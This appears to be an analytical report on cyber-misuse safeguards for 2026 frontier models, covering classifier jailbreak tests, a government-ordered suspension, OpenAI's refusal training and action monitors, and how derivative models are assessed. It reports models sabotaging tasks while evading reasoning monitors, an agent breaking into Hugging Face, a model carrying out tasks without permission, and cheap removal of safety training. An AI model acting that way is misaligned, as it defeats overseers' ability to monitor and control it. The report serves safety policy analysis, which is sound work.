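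| Trajectory Labs, a testing firm | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | An exploit for one Firefox flaw and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | Partial progress towards a universal jailbreak |

Anthropic's launch announcement cited over 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing that found no universal jailbreak. Most of that testing was on Opus 4.8, which had the same classifier as Fable 5 but a different probe. Participants could not automate their attempts through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. A criminal with a paid account might be able to do both. The result is still useful, because about 100,000 attempts produced only two narrow successes, but it shows less about Fable 5 than the announcement suggested.

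AISI's test is more informative because its experts tested the safeguards that Anthropic launched. Within a few hours, they could get the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long one. AISI was still working on the method when Anthropic released the model. It warned that the time it had spent could not be used to compare Fable 5's safeguards with others, because it had been adapting its methods to longer tasks.

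These results fit what Anthropic expected. It thought the classifiers would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It aimed to make finding one slow and difficult enough for its staff to notice and respond before anyone used a jailbreak at scale.

### Why most blocked sessions are harmless

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, counting biology and the other restricted topics as well as cybersecurity. Nearly all of the affected users could be innocent, and many could be defenders.

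The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people have a million sessions with a public model, and one in 1,000 is an attempt at misuse.

| Kind of session | Sessions | Share flagged | Sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted misuse | 1,000 | 99% | 990 |
| Defensive security work | 30,000 | 70% | 21,000 |
| Everything else | 969,000 | 2% | 19,380 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 4.1% | 41,370 |

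The share of flagged sessions that are really misuse is:

misuse flagged ÷ all sessions flagged = 990 ÷ 41,370 = about 2.4%

Almost 98% of the flagged sessions are therefore harmless, even though the classifier catches 99% of misuse. Harmless sessions are so much more common that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than there are attackers. Catching the last ten attackers would leave the share of flagged sessions that are misuse at 2.4%, and halving the false alarms would raise it only to 4.7%.

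A false alarm rate averaged over all users also doesn't show which users get the false alarms. In the example, defenders account for 3% of the harmless sessions but 52% of the false alarms. Their work resembles an attacker's, so a classifier that rarely interrupts a novelist may interrupt a security researcher most of the time. The researcher then gets weaker answers, or an automated scan stops halfway. At the launch, Anthropic advised people who do such work to apply through its verification programme for access to Opus 4.8 with fewer restrictions. Approved researchers could then do the work, but with a model much worse at writing exploits than the one they had been blocked from using.

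The developer can interrupt fewer defensive sessions by letting more attackers through. If a looser setting flags only 20% of defensive sessions but catches only 90% of misuse, it interrupts 15,000 fewer defensive sessions than the stricter setting and misses 90 more attempts at misuse. The stricter setting therefore interrupts about 167 more defensive sessions for each additional attempt it stops. That is worthwhile if the typical attempt would produce a working exploit for a browser, but not if it would produce something that any other model could write.

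The high share of false positives is also a reason to respond mildly to a flag. In this example, closing every flagged account would remove about 41 harmless users for each attacker. Switching flagged users to Opus 4.8 instead lets the harmless ones keep working.

### The suspension of June 2026

A US export-control order came three days after the launch of both models and led Anthropic to switch them off on 12 June. According to Anthropic's statement that day, the order barred foreign nationals from using the models, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

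The government's letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. The source was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws described in the report. Every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4, could produce the demonstration exploit. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had gained access only to routine defensive work, which the safeguards blocked as part of their safety margin, and not to the skills that set Mythos 5 apart.

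This is strong evidence that the outputs in the report were not very dangerous, but weaker evidence about the technique, because the same method might have worked on harder problems that the researchers did not try. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in showing that the finding was minor, and its first account was less complete than its later one. On 12 June it described a demonstration that identified a small number of minor, previously known flaws. It did not mention the exploit code until its 30 June account, published after two weeks of reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon.

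Anthropic complied with the order but objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that every developer's safeguards have similar weaknesses, so applying the same standard to all of them would essentially stop the release of new frontier models. It asked for a process set out in law, with transparent rules and technical evidence, and did not object to government power over releases in itself.

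#### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour described in the Amazon report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the answers that still get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The change also caused more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that they considered both extraordinarily strong.

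Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to notify it promptly of significant jailbreaks. It opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5, and began setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access for the other Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad.

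The episode had shown that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a severity scale from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, the score is 0 and the other three factors do not count.

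Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have been serious, on the assumption that no other tool could have found it. The same behaviour would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. By this reasoning, the Amazon finding would also score 0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right.

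The principle is sensible for judging one incident, but it becomes more lenient over time. Each new public model adds to the existing tools against which a failure is compared, so the same failure looks less serious every few months. If several developers release stronger models with unreliable safeguards, each can cite the others' models to play down its own failures.

#### Why a fault in one version stopped both

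The Amazon report concerned Fable 5's safeguards and revealed no fault in Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had no such cyber safeguards to bypass, because Anthropic relied on choosing that model's users carefully. Yet Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 on the same evening as the public lost Fable 5.

The export control on access by foreign nationals probably covered both products because the government was trying to control a capability they share. If Fable 5's safeguards could fail, foreign users might reach the abilities of Mythos 5 through the public version. The restricted version gave those abilities directly to its partners, some of whom were abroad. This explanation is an inference, since the letter did not give the government's reasoning.

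*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models and recommends that developers and their customers consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. With such checks, Anthropic might have kept both models running for Americans. The other way to reduce the danger would be to give defenders a separate model, but that would mean training and maintaining two, and selling one model in two versions is appealing partly because it avoids that expense.

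### What changed in version 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, again as two versions of one set of weights. The main change for the public was that Fable 5.1 is allowed to search for flaws in source code, though it still blocks such searches in compiled programs.

Anthropic reasons that people who defend software usually have its source code, while people who search compiled programs are more often attackers. This rule is much easier for a classifier to apply than the earlier one because it depends on the type of file the user has supplied. However, much important software is open-source, including FFmpeg and the Linux kernel, and attackers can download that code as easily as maintainers can.

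The concession probably gives attackers little, because a public model with the same ability was already available. Anthropic tests models on open-source programs by asking them to find a flaw and exploit it as far as they can:

| Model | Targets where the model caused at least a memory error | Targets where it took full control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
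| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |

Opus 5, which was open to anyone and already allowed searching source code for flaws, found them about as often as the restricted models did. Mythos 5.1 was better at exploiting flaws, and on the Firefox test it completed an exploit in 245 of 250 trials. Fable 5.1 still blocks exploit-writing.

The June suspension was the government's response to learning that Fable 5 could be made to identify flaws in software. Less than three months later, Anthropic let the public ask the model's successor for that kind of help, at least where the source code is available. Either the original finding was as minor as Anthropic claimed, or stronger public models had made it minor by September.

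Fable 5.1 causes fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, including in secure coding and repair work, but more than Opus 5, because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for the more capable underlying model. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, although the stronger Opus 5 has been available since July. One likely reason is that Opus 5 is much better at writing exploits, so sending blocked requests to it would give users some of the help that the classifier is meant to block.

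In Anthropic's tests, the new classifiers flagged every example of harmful cyber work, and the model resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 did. The company found no jailbreak that it rated critical, the highest level on its draft scale. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing the new safeguards and reported 11 possible breaches. One was permitted repair work, and six produced no working exploit. The other four produced exploits, but a second, weaker model had supplied the crucial steps, and Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as much without Fable 5.

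That defence is reasonable for these tasks, which involved flaws that were already public. It would be less reassuring if Fable 5.1 could produce harmless-looking pieces that no weaker model could. A classifier that checks only the current conversation cannot detect what the user will do with the pieces elsewhere. The 30-day records help only if all the pieces came from Anthropic's models.

### How OpenAI divides Astra

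OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also gives the public and vetted users different sets of abilities, but more of the protection is built into the model. OpenAI had improved the classifiers for GPT-5.6 Sol, and for Astra it concentrated on training the model to refuse. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Sol failed to refuse 41% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 8.5% for Astra. These figures are not comparable with the 5% of tasks that Anthropic's automated attacker completed through Fable 5, because each company wrote its own tests and the attacker had many turns to finish a task, while a refusal rate counts requests.

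A trained refusal normally applies to everyone who uses the same weights. To treat groups of users differently, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more or less depending on a setting. OpenAI applies a stricter setting to accounts it considers higher-risk, which makes the model refuse a wider range of work that could serve either defence or attack. It also monitors these accounts across conversations, which should help it notice an attack split into small parts. According to Android Central, ordinary users can get help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security, but not with creating exploits.

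OpenAI also monitors Astra's tool use, in case the model itself takes an unauthorised action. If the monitor flags an action, a user of ChatGPT or of the coding agent Codex may have to review it before the task continues. In software that uses the API, the task stops. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that this monitoring takes significant computing power.

Astra's monitor can raise false alarms for people whose work has nothing to do with security. OpenAI warned that it might interrupt long-running tasks and work that does not appear related to cybersecurity, as well as legitimate defensive work. An interrupted Fable 5 user can often continue with Opus 4.8, but a task interrupted by Astra's monitor may stay unfinished until someone returns to it.

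One weakness of the monitor is that it relies partly on reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. Astra controls this reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told Astra to sabotage certain tasks secretly, it sometimes evaded the monitors. OpenAI has seen this mostly in tests where Astra was asked to evade them, and found Astra less likely than Sol to break security rules overall. Still, the monitor is meant to catch cases where the model's training has failed, and the model's written reasoning is least trustworthy in those cases.

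### Whether a removable layer is enough

The best argument for releasing models this way is that it benefits the public greatly while helping attackers little. Anthropic's early data showed that Fable 5 users got essentially the performance of Mythos 5 in more than 95% of sessions. Withholding the model would have denied those users its programming and scientific skills to prevent misuse in a tiny minority of sessions. Because Anthropic runs the model on hosted services, it could retrain a classifier and restore the product in 19 days, which no one could do for published weights.

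Several layers of protection are also better than one. If a trained refusal, a classifier and a monitor each miss a hypothetical 10% of attacks independently, only 0.1% get past all three. But a request disguised well enough to get past one layer is more likely to get past the next. If the refusal still misses 10%, but the classifier misses half of those and the monitor misses half of what is left, 2.5% of attacks succeed, which is 25 times as many. Developers' tests of separate layers therefore reveal less than tests of the complete product, such as AISI's.

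The main objection is that the public model still has the dangerous ability. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would give an attacker something close to Mythos 5, a more capable assistant than a jailbroken older model. Each stronger model makes the same failure more dangerous, even if the classifiers stay as good as before. Earlier research on unlearning suggests that developers are unlikely to be able to remove the ability, so the practical options are to guard it or withhold it.

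A model can also lose its safeguards without a jailbreak. Classifiers run separately from the model, so a stolen copy of the weights would not include them. The copy would still have its trained refusals, but further training can remove those cheaply. Developers also turn safeguards off for their own tests, as OpenAI had done when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

Much then depends on how quickly a developer notices a failure. Anthropic claims only that breaking its safeguards takes long enough for it to respond. But an attacker needs just one good exploit, which still works after Anthropic closes the account. The Amazon case is not evidence that Anthropic would notice in time, because the researchers wrote a report about what they had done, which a criminal would not do. The AISI result suggests that a skilled team can make real progress in days, though criminals would work without Anthropic's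 cooperation and might lose their accounts.

On the available evidence, releasing Fable 5 was defensible. Testers had found no universal jailbreak, the known failures involved work that weaker public models could do, and Anthropic fixed them. That judgement applies only to this model with these safeguards. In November, Amodei paused the general release of new frontier models because, he said, Anthropic's misuse classifiers were not yet good enough, although similar classifiers had been in use on Fable 5 since June.

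## When a derivative needs its own assessment, and who must make it

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within 26 days it had also released GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and an agent product called dots. Before each later launch, it could either rely on an assessment it had already made or test again. Relying on the old assessment may miss a new danger, but testing everything again is slow, and a company that launches something every week or two may be tempted to rush it.

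How well a parent model's assessment applies to a derivative depends on what it measured. Cyber capability comes largely from a model's weights, so the parent's capability rating is good evidence about the derivative. Refusal behavior is easier to change than capability, even with a little training. GPT-6 Sol had cyber scores roughly comparable to those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI rated both models High. But GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% of forbidden cyber requests in jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a cyber safety test based on ordinary chats, it scored slightly lower, at 95.7% compared with 98.3%. Reusing the older model's refusal results would have understated the new model's safety on the jailbreak tests and overstated it on ordinary chats.

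### What the developers' policies require

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already deals with the risks. OpenAI gives four examples:

- a frontier model that it plans to release outside the company
- an agent system, even one for internal use, that substantially extends what AI can do
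- a significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, publishing the weights or adding major features, if the earlier reports no longer fit
- an incremental update or distilled model with an unexpectedly significant increase in capability

The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. The last example is hard to apply because OpenAI has to test an update to find out whether it is unexpectedly capable.

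OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly addresses this problem. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May to explain how the company complies with laws such as California's and the European Union's, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its own decisions. Under the newer framework, OpenAI "may" run "light touch" tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed, but it has not promised to test every update. The results help OpenAI decide whether it needs more safeguards or a new report.

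Under a footnote in the Preparedness Framework, a model that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from a parent below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. This exemption covered much more when OpenAI wrote it in April 2025 than it does now, because Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are all High or Critical in cyber capability and their derivatives don't qualify.

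Anthropic's main trigger for a new risk analysis is also a significant increase in capability. Earlier versions of its policy required reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The time limit was useful because small changes add up. Ten updates that each improve a model by 5% make it about 63% better overall, though no single update looks significant.

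The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a risk assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Later versions of the model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Google DeepMind itself judges whether a change is large enough to require one, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for their own models.

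### Dots: the same model with more time and tools

Dots are agents that run continuously on GPT-6 Astra. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, handles recurring work, follows up by email and text message, and can delegate tasks to other agents. OpenAI did not repeat Astra's cyber capability tests for dots. In an appendix to Astra's system card, OpenAI carried over the Critical rating and reported new tests of what the product had changed:

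| Subject of the test | Result |
|---|---|
| Malicious emails meant to take control of a dot | No successful attack among 16,600 emails, or in 2,638 further attempts that adapted to the dot's responses |
| Permissions or circumstances that change during a task | Correct behaviour in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 with an explicit change of permission |
| Keeping to the limits of each task in a series | No severe breaches; moderate ones in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and last, and 19.7% with ten |
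| Astra's cyber safeguards | Blocked 92% of exploit development and attack testing, the same as in OpenAI's coding agent; blocked 87.5% of high-risk cyber activity, compared with 85% in the coding agent |

Carrying over the rating was reasonable, because Critical is OpenAI's highest level and a new test could not have raised it. Carrying over a High rating would be riskier. AISI found that models get further in simulated attacks when they can use more tokens, so an agent that works for days might do things its base model could not do in a short session. A product built on a High model could then cross the Critical threshold without any change to the weights.

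In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose rating this kind of independence separately, on an autonomy scale from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, create further agents or change its own deployment. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards their most restricted tier even if its other scores are lower. A dot works for long periods with delegated authority, which fits level 3, and its use of other agents suggests level 4.

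The results on series of tasks show why OpenAI needed to test the product as well as the model. The rate of moderate breaches roughly doubled when the number of intervening tasks doubled. Two measurements cannot establish a trend, but users may give a dot hundreds of tasks over several months, far more than the test included.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a failed version of a usable base

On 28 September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Astra's planned successor. Schenck (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*, attributes the decision to the model's misbehaviour. According to DonanımHaber's *OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Sol modelini tanıttı*, OpenAI had found that the model did worse than before in some safety tests and might carry out tasks without human permission. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training.

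OpenAI can reject the finished model and keep its base without contradiction, because a tendency to exceed instructions may come from post-training, and different post-training may correct it. The cyber capability is less likely to disappear, so OpenAI has more reason to apply a high cyber rating to the next version than a failed alignment test. A passed alignment test should not carry over automatically either. OpenAI had reported that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet Astra's immediate successor was not fit for release.

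By the end of November, OpenAI was offering GPT-6.2 Astra. The version number alone does not establish that this model used the same base as the shelved one. If it did, its release would show that a failed derivative need not rule out later ones built on the same base.

### GPT-6.1 Sol: close to Astra at a lower price

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol the day after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* presents the model as an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol that nearly matches Astra in programming, computer use and professional work, at a fifth of the price per token. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, places GPT-6.1 Sol one point below Astra on a general intelligence index and four points above GPT-6 Sol.

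A small difference in general performance does not guarantee a small difference in cyber capability. GPT-6 Sol was only five points below Astra on the same index, but OpenAI's cyber tests found much larger gaps:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | 81.7% | 43.4% |
| Exploits for recently disclosed flaws | 31.5% | 5.5% | 0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | 85.4% | 66.3% | 34.2% |
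| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 22.1% | 11.6% |
| Sandbox Bench | 10 of 22 targets | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

OpenAI rated the cyber capability of GPT-6 Sol and Luna as High and that of Astra as Critical. In one week, GPT-6.1 Sol then closed most of the gap with Astra in general capability. Artificial Analysis reports that it gained 12 points on a test of command-line work, and Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* reports that it matched Astra on one programming test. Since cyber capability seems to grow out of general programming skill, these gains are a good reason to test GPT-6.1 Sol's cyber capability rather than assume that GPT-6 Sol's rating still applies.

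Under OpenAI's access rules, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for GPT-6 Sol, but normally not for GPT-6.1 Sol or Astra. This grouping suggests that OpenAI considers GPT-6.1 Sol's cyber capability greater than GPT-6 Sol's, but it doesn't establish whether GPT-6.1 Sol is High or Critical.

The lower price can matter to an attacker even if the model is weaker. On the index tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol costs $0.72 per task and Astra $3.26, so the same money pays for about 4.5 times as many attempts with the cheaper model. Suppose each hacking attempt costs as much as one of these tasks, attempts are independent, and Astra succeeds in 10% of them and the cheaper model in 5% (both rates are invented). Then $32.60 pays for ten attempts with Astra and a 65% chance of at least one success, or 45 attempts with the cheaper model and a 90% chance. A large fall in price can therefore increase risk without an increase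 in skill. OpenAI's examples of changes that require assessment do not include price.

OpenAI has assessed other updates quickly. For its August updates to GPT-5.6, it reported measuring capabilities at maximum reasoning effort and safety at the lowest setting in use, because most people use the model at that setting. It kept the safeguards from the original system card. Retesting the model while keeping its safeguards is more reliable than reusing the whole original assessment, and quicker than designing new safeguards for every update.

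### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys such a model or a "substantially modified" version of one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

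The act does not define how much change is substantial, but it requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide. OpenAI's framework for this purpose, the Frontier Governance Framework, gives no specific test for substantial change. Its list of reasons to update a report applies to models covered by the EU's AI Act. If OpenAI treated a large update as a small one, outsiders would therefore find it hard to show that it had broken its own rule.

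The law may still require more than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. For its legal duties, OpenAI includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, while the framework covers only much larger disasters. A derivative could therefore create a legally relevant risk long before it reaches one of the framework's thresholds.

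New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025 treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. That clause would have covered some expensive derivatives that fall below a limit based on training computation, but not a model whose computing cost $4 million, however capable it was. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's.

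### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and more if a model poses systemic risk. The law presumes this risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run and includes any later development by the same provider. Products that a company makes from one base can therefore legally count as the same model.

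Under the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the act, a provider must still update its report when it has reason to think its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. OpenAI lists three such reasons: further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. Every six months, it also reviews whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model has not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable one within a month, or if the model's safety is similar to or better than that of one already assessed.

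The second exception is convenient for a company that releases models often. The new model will need its own report, but the exception leaves the older report out of date while people still use the older model.

#### The one-third rule

Another company that modifies a model can become its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, the indicative test is whether the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original model. If that amount is unknown and the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier can use one third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations as the threshold instead.

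A common estimate of training computation is:

computation = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 25 trillion tokens, and another firm then fine-tunes the whole model on 1 billion tokens of worked exploits.

| Stage | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2.5 × 10¹³) | 3 × 10²⁵ |
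| One-third line | (3 × 10²⁵) ÷ 3 | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| Fine-tuning on exploits | 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |

The fine-tuning takes 0.004% of the original computation, about 1/8,300 of the threshold. The firm would have to train on more than 8 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, yet a billion tokens of worked exploits might be enough to make the model considerably better at hacking. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber solved about 50% more ExploitGym challenges than its parent model, although OpenAI did not report how much computation the extra training took.

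Removing safeguards can take even less. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model, for under $200 of computing. This made the model's existing skills easier to misuse, though it did not necessarily make the model more skilled.

The one-third rule is a reasonable way to decide when another company has done enough work to take over a provider's duties, but it is a poor test of danger because capability does not rise in proportion to computation. A small modification may therefore need a security assessment even though the company that made it has not become the model's provider.

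### Three ways to assess derivatives

A developer could assess the base model once and give every derivative the same rating, assess each product separately, or rate each checkpoint and approve it only for certain forms of release. Under the third approach, a checkpoint might at first be limited to isolated internal tests, then go to vetted partners, and reach the public only after further tests.

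| Method | When it might let a dangerous derivative through | When it might hold a harmless one back |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the base once | Post-training, distillation from a stronger model or new tools add a skill after a low rating | The base gets a high rating, but some derivatives never become capable enough to be dangerous |
| Assess each product | The developer rushes the test, or the model underperforms | A false alarm or a long queue for testing delays the release |
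| Rate each checkpoint | The product gives the model tools or working time that the test did not include | The developer is slow to test a harmless new version |

Rating the base model once avoids repeated testing and keeps ratings consistent across products, but it is hard to do well. Without post-training, a base model would fail many agent tests that a later product might pass. The developer would therefore have to train a temporary version to be as good at hacking as possible, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss. Even then, a better training method could later make the rating too low.

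Giving every derivative its base model's rating is reasonably safe when that rating is high but much less safe when it is low. Suppose a base model gets a high rating, but only eight of its 20 derivatives are dangerous. Applying the high rating to all 20 stops those eight and needlessly restricts the other 12. If the base model instead gets a low rating and later training makes two derivatives dangerous, both get through.

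Testing each product can correct both errors. GPT-6 Luna is rated High under this approach, even though OpenAI trained it with the same types of data and methods as Astra. Testing each product also lets a developer focus on the differences that matter. In biology, OpenAI did not test Luna separately for Critical capability because it had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for High. This shortcut is sensible if the tests are good and the older model was assessed properly. Repeating it across many generations would be less reliable, because an error in the first assessment would affect every later one.

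Checkpoint ratings work better for models that change during development, as Claude Mythos Preview did between AISI's two reports. OpenAI already does part of this internally. After the Hugging Face incident, it began requiring models in the Astra line to pass alignment tests before internal use. Models that pass then go through a period of restricted use, much like the 14-day wait that Anthropic plans.

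A checkpoint rating would not have been enough for dots, because they use Astra's weights and the changes are in the product. Such a rating also does not cover products that use several models together. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) describes tests in which agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models combined flaws to escape isolated virtual environments. Scoring each model separately would not measure what the models could do together.

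The most defensible arrangement combines the last two methods. A derivative would keep its parent's capability rating until tests of its own checkpoint, with refusals disabled, justified a lower one. The developer would then test each product's safeguards, along with the tools and working time it gives the model. This would delay some harmless models, usually by days or weeks, but releasing a dangerous one would be worse because nobody can take back the exploits it has already written.

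### Who should do the assessing

The original developer is best placed to test its own derivatives because it has the weights, the training history and the versions that do not refuse requests, but it also gains from an early release. Toh and Jain compare three arrangements: developers rate their own systems, regulators set legal limits, or an independent body certifies each rating against published criteria. They consider self-assessment fast but unverified, and legal limits authoritative but slow and imprecise. They favour an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute.

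An institute would probably struggle to repeat every test for every update. It could instead check a sample of the cases where a developer gave a derivative its parent's rating, and run its own tests when the developer claims that a derivative is less dangerous than its parent. Those claims deserve the most attention because they let the developer loosen restrictions.

#### Outside firms that fine-tune a model

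Responsibility is less clear when one company modifies another's model. If the developer hosts the model and sells fine-tuning as a service, it can examine the training data, test the result and withdraw access. This protection is incomplete. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers used a developer's fine-tuning service to remove a closed model's safety training. But the developer could at least detect such a change and shut the model down.

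When a model's weights are open, its original developer may never learn that a derivative exists. Toh and Jain conclude that evaluating a base model reveals little about its derivatives. Their evidence supports this for refusals, which are easy to remove. It is much less convincing for capability, because a developer can test the model with its refusals off and after training it for attacks. Such a test can't cover every future method, but it gives the public more information than a test of the model as published.

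A small firm that fine-tunes a large model may have no legal duty to do that work. The firm in the worked example would not become a provider under the EU's one-third rule. California's act would not cover it either, because the act applies to developers that themselves use enough computation to train a frontier model. The firm might have other duties, for instance if it built the model into a high-risk system, but these might not include testing for cyber capability.

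The original developer therefore has to consider likely modifications before it makes them possible. OpenAI's framework requires this in principle, because its list of significant changes includes letting customers fine-tune a model and publishing the model's weights. An outside firm should still have to report any modification intended to improve a model's hacking ability or weaken its refusals, regardless of how much computation the modification used. The firm knows what it trained the model to do, even when it cannot afford a full assessment.

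### The missing record of lineage

A rule that a derivative keeps its parent's rating works only if people know which model is the parent. Developers publish this information unevenly:

| Product | What a public source gives as its origin | What this leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Built on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) | Which checkpoint of Sol OpenAI used |
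| GPT-6 Cyber | A version of Astra with security training, according to Help Net Security | Whether training continued from the released Astra or an earlier checkpoint |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | The same types of data and training as Astra, according to OpenAI | Whether they share Astra's base or have others |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | An upgrade to GPT-6 Sol, according to OpenAI | Whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 Sol further, distilled a stronger model or used a new base |

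The description of GPT-6 Cyber names Astra as its parent model, a detail that other reports of its launch left out. If this is right, GPT-6 Cyber's lead over Astra on ExploitGym roughly measures what specialised training added. Both models are rated Critical. GPT-5.6-Cyber also kept the High rating of its parent, Sol, but OpenAI tested it again before launch rather than assuming that the rating still applied.

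Microsoft's model catalogue entry, *gpt-6.1-sol*, lists GPT-6.1 Sol in the "GPT-6 Sol family" and gives its version as 2026-09-29. Customers can use this to identify the release, but not to determine whether its weights descend from Astra's. If they do, that would be a reason to start from a Critical rating.

A model's lineage can also have legal consequences. Under the EU guidelines, an upgrade trained from GPT-6 Sol would be part of GPT-6 Sol's lifecycle, while a model with a new pretraining run would start a new lifecycle. A developer could therefore have different reporting duties for two products with equal scores and similar names.

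A useful record could be short. It would give each pretraining run and released checkpoint an identifier, and list the immediate parent, any models whose outputs the developer used for distillation, the capability assessment that applies, and later changes to safeguards and tools. The developer would not have to publish its weights, data or training methods.

Companies might object that the record would help competitors work out how often a company pretrains a new base model and which of its products are cheap derivatives. They could give the full record to a regulator or safety institute and publish only the identifiers and the assessment that covers each product. Customers could still see when two products share a base, and outside testers who found a dangerous ability in one product would know which others to check.
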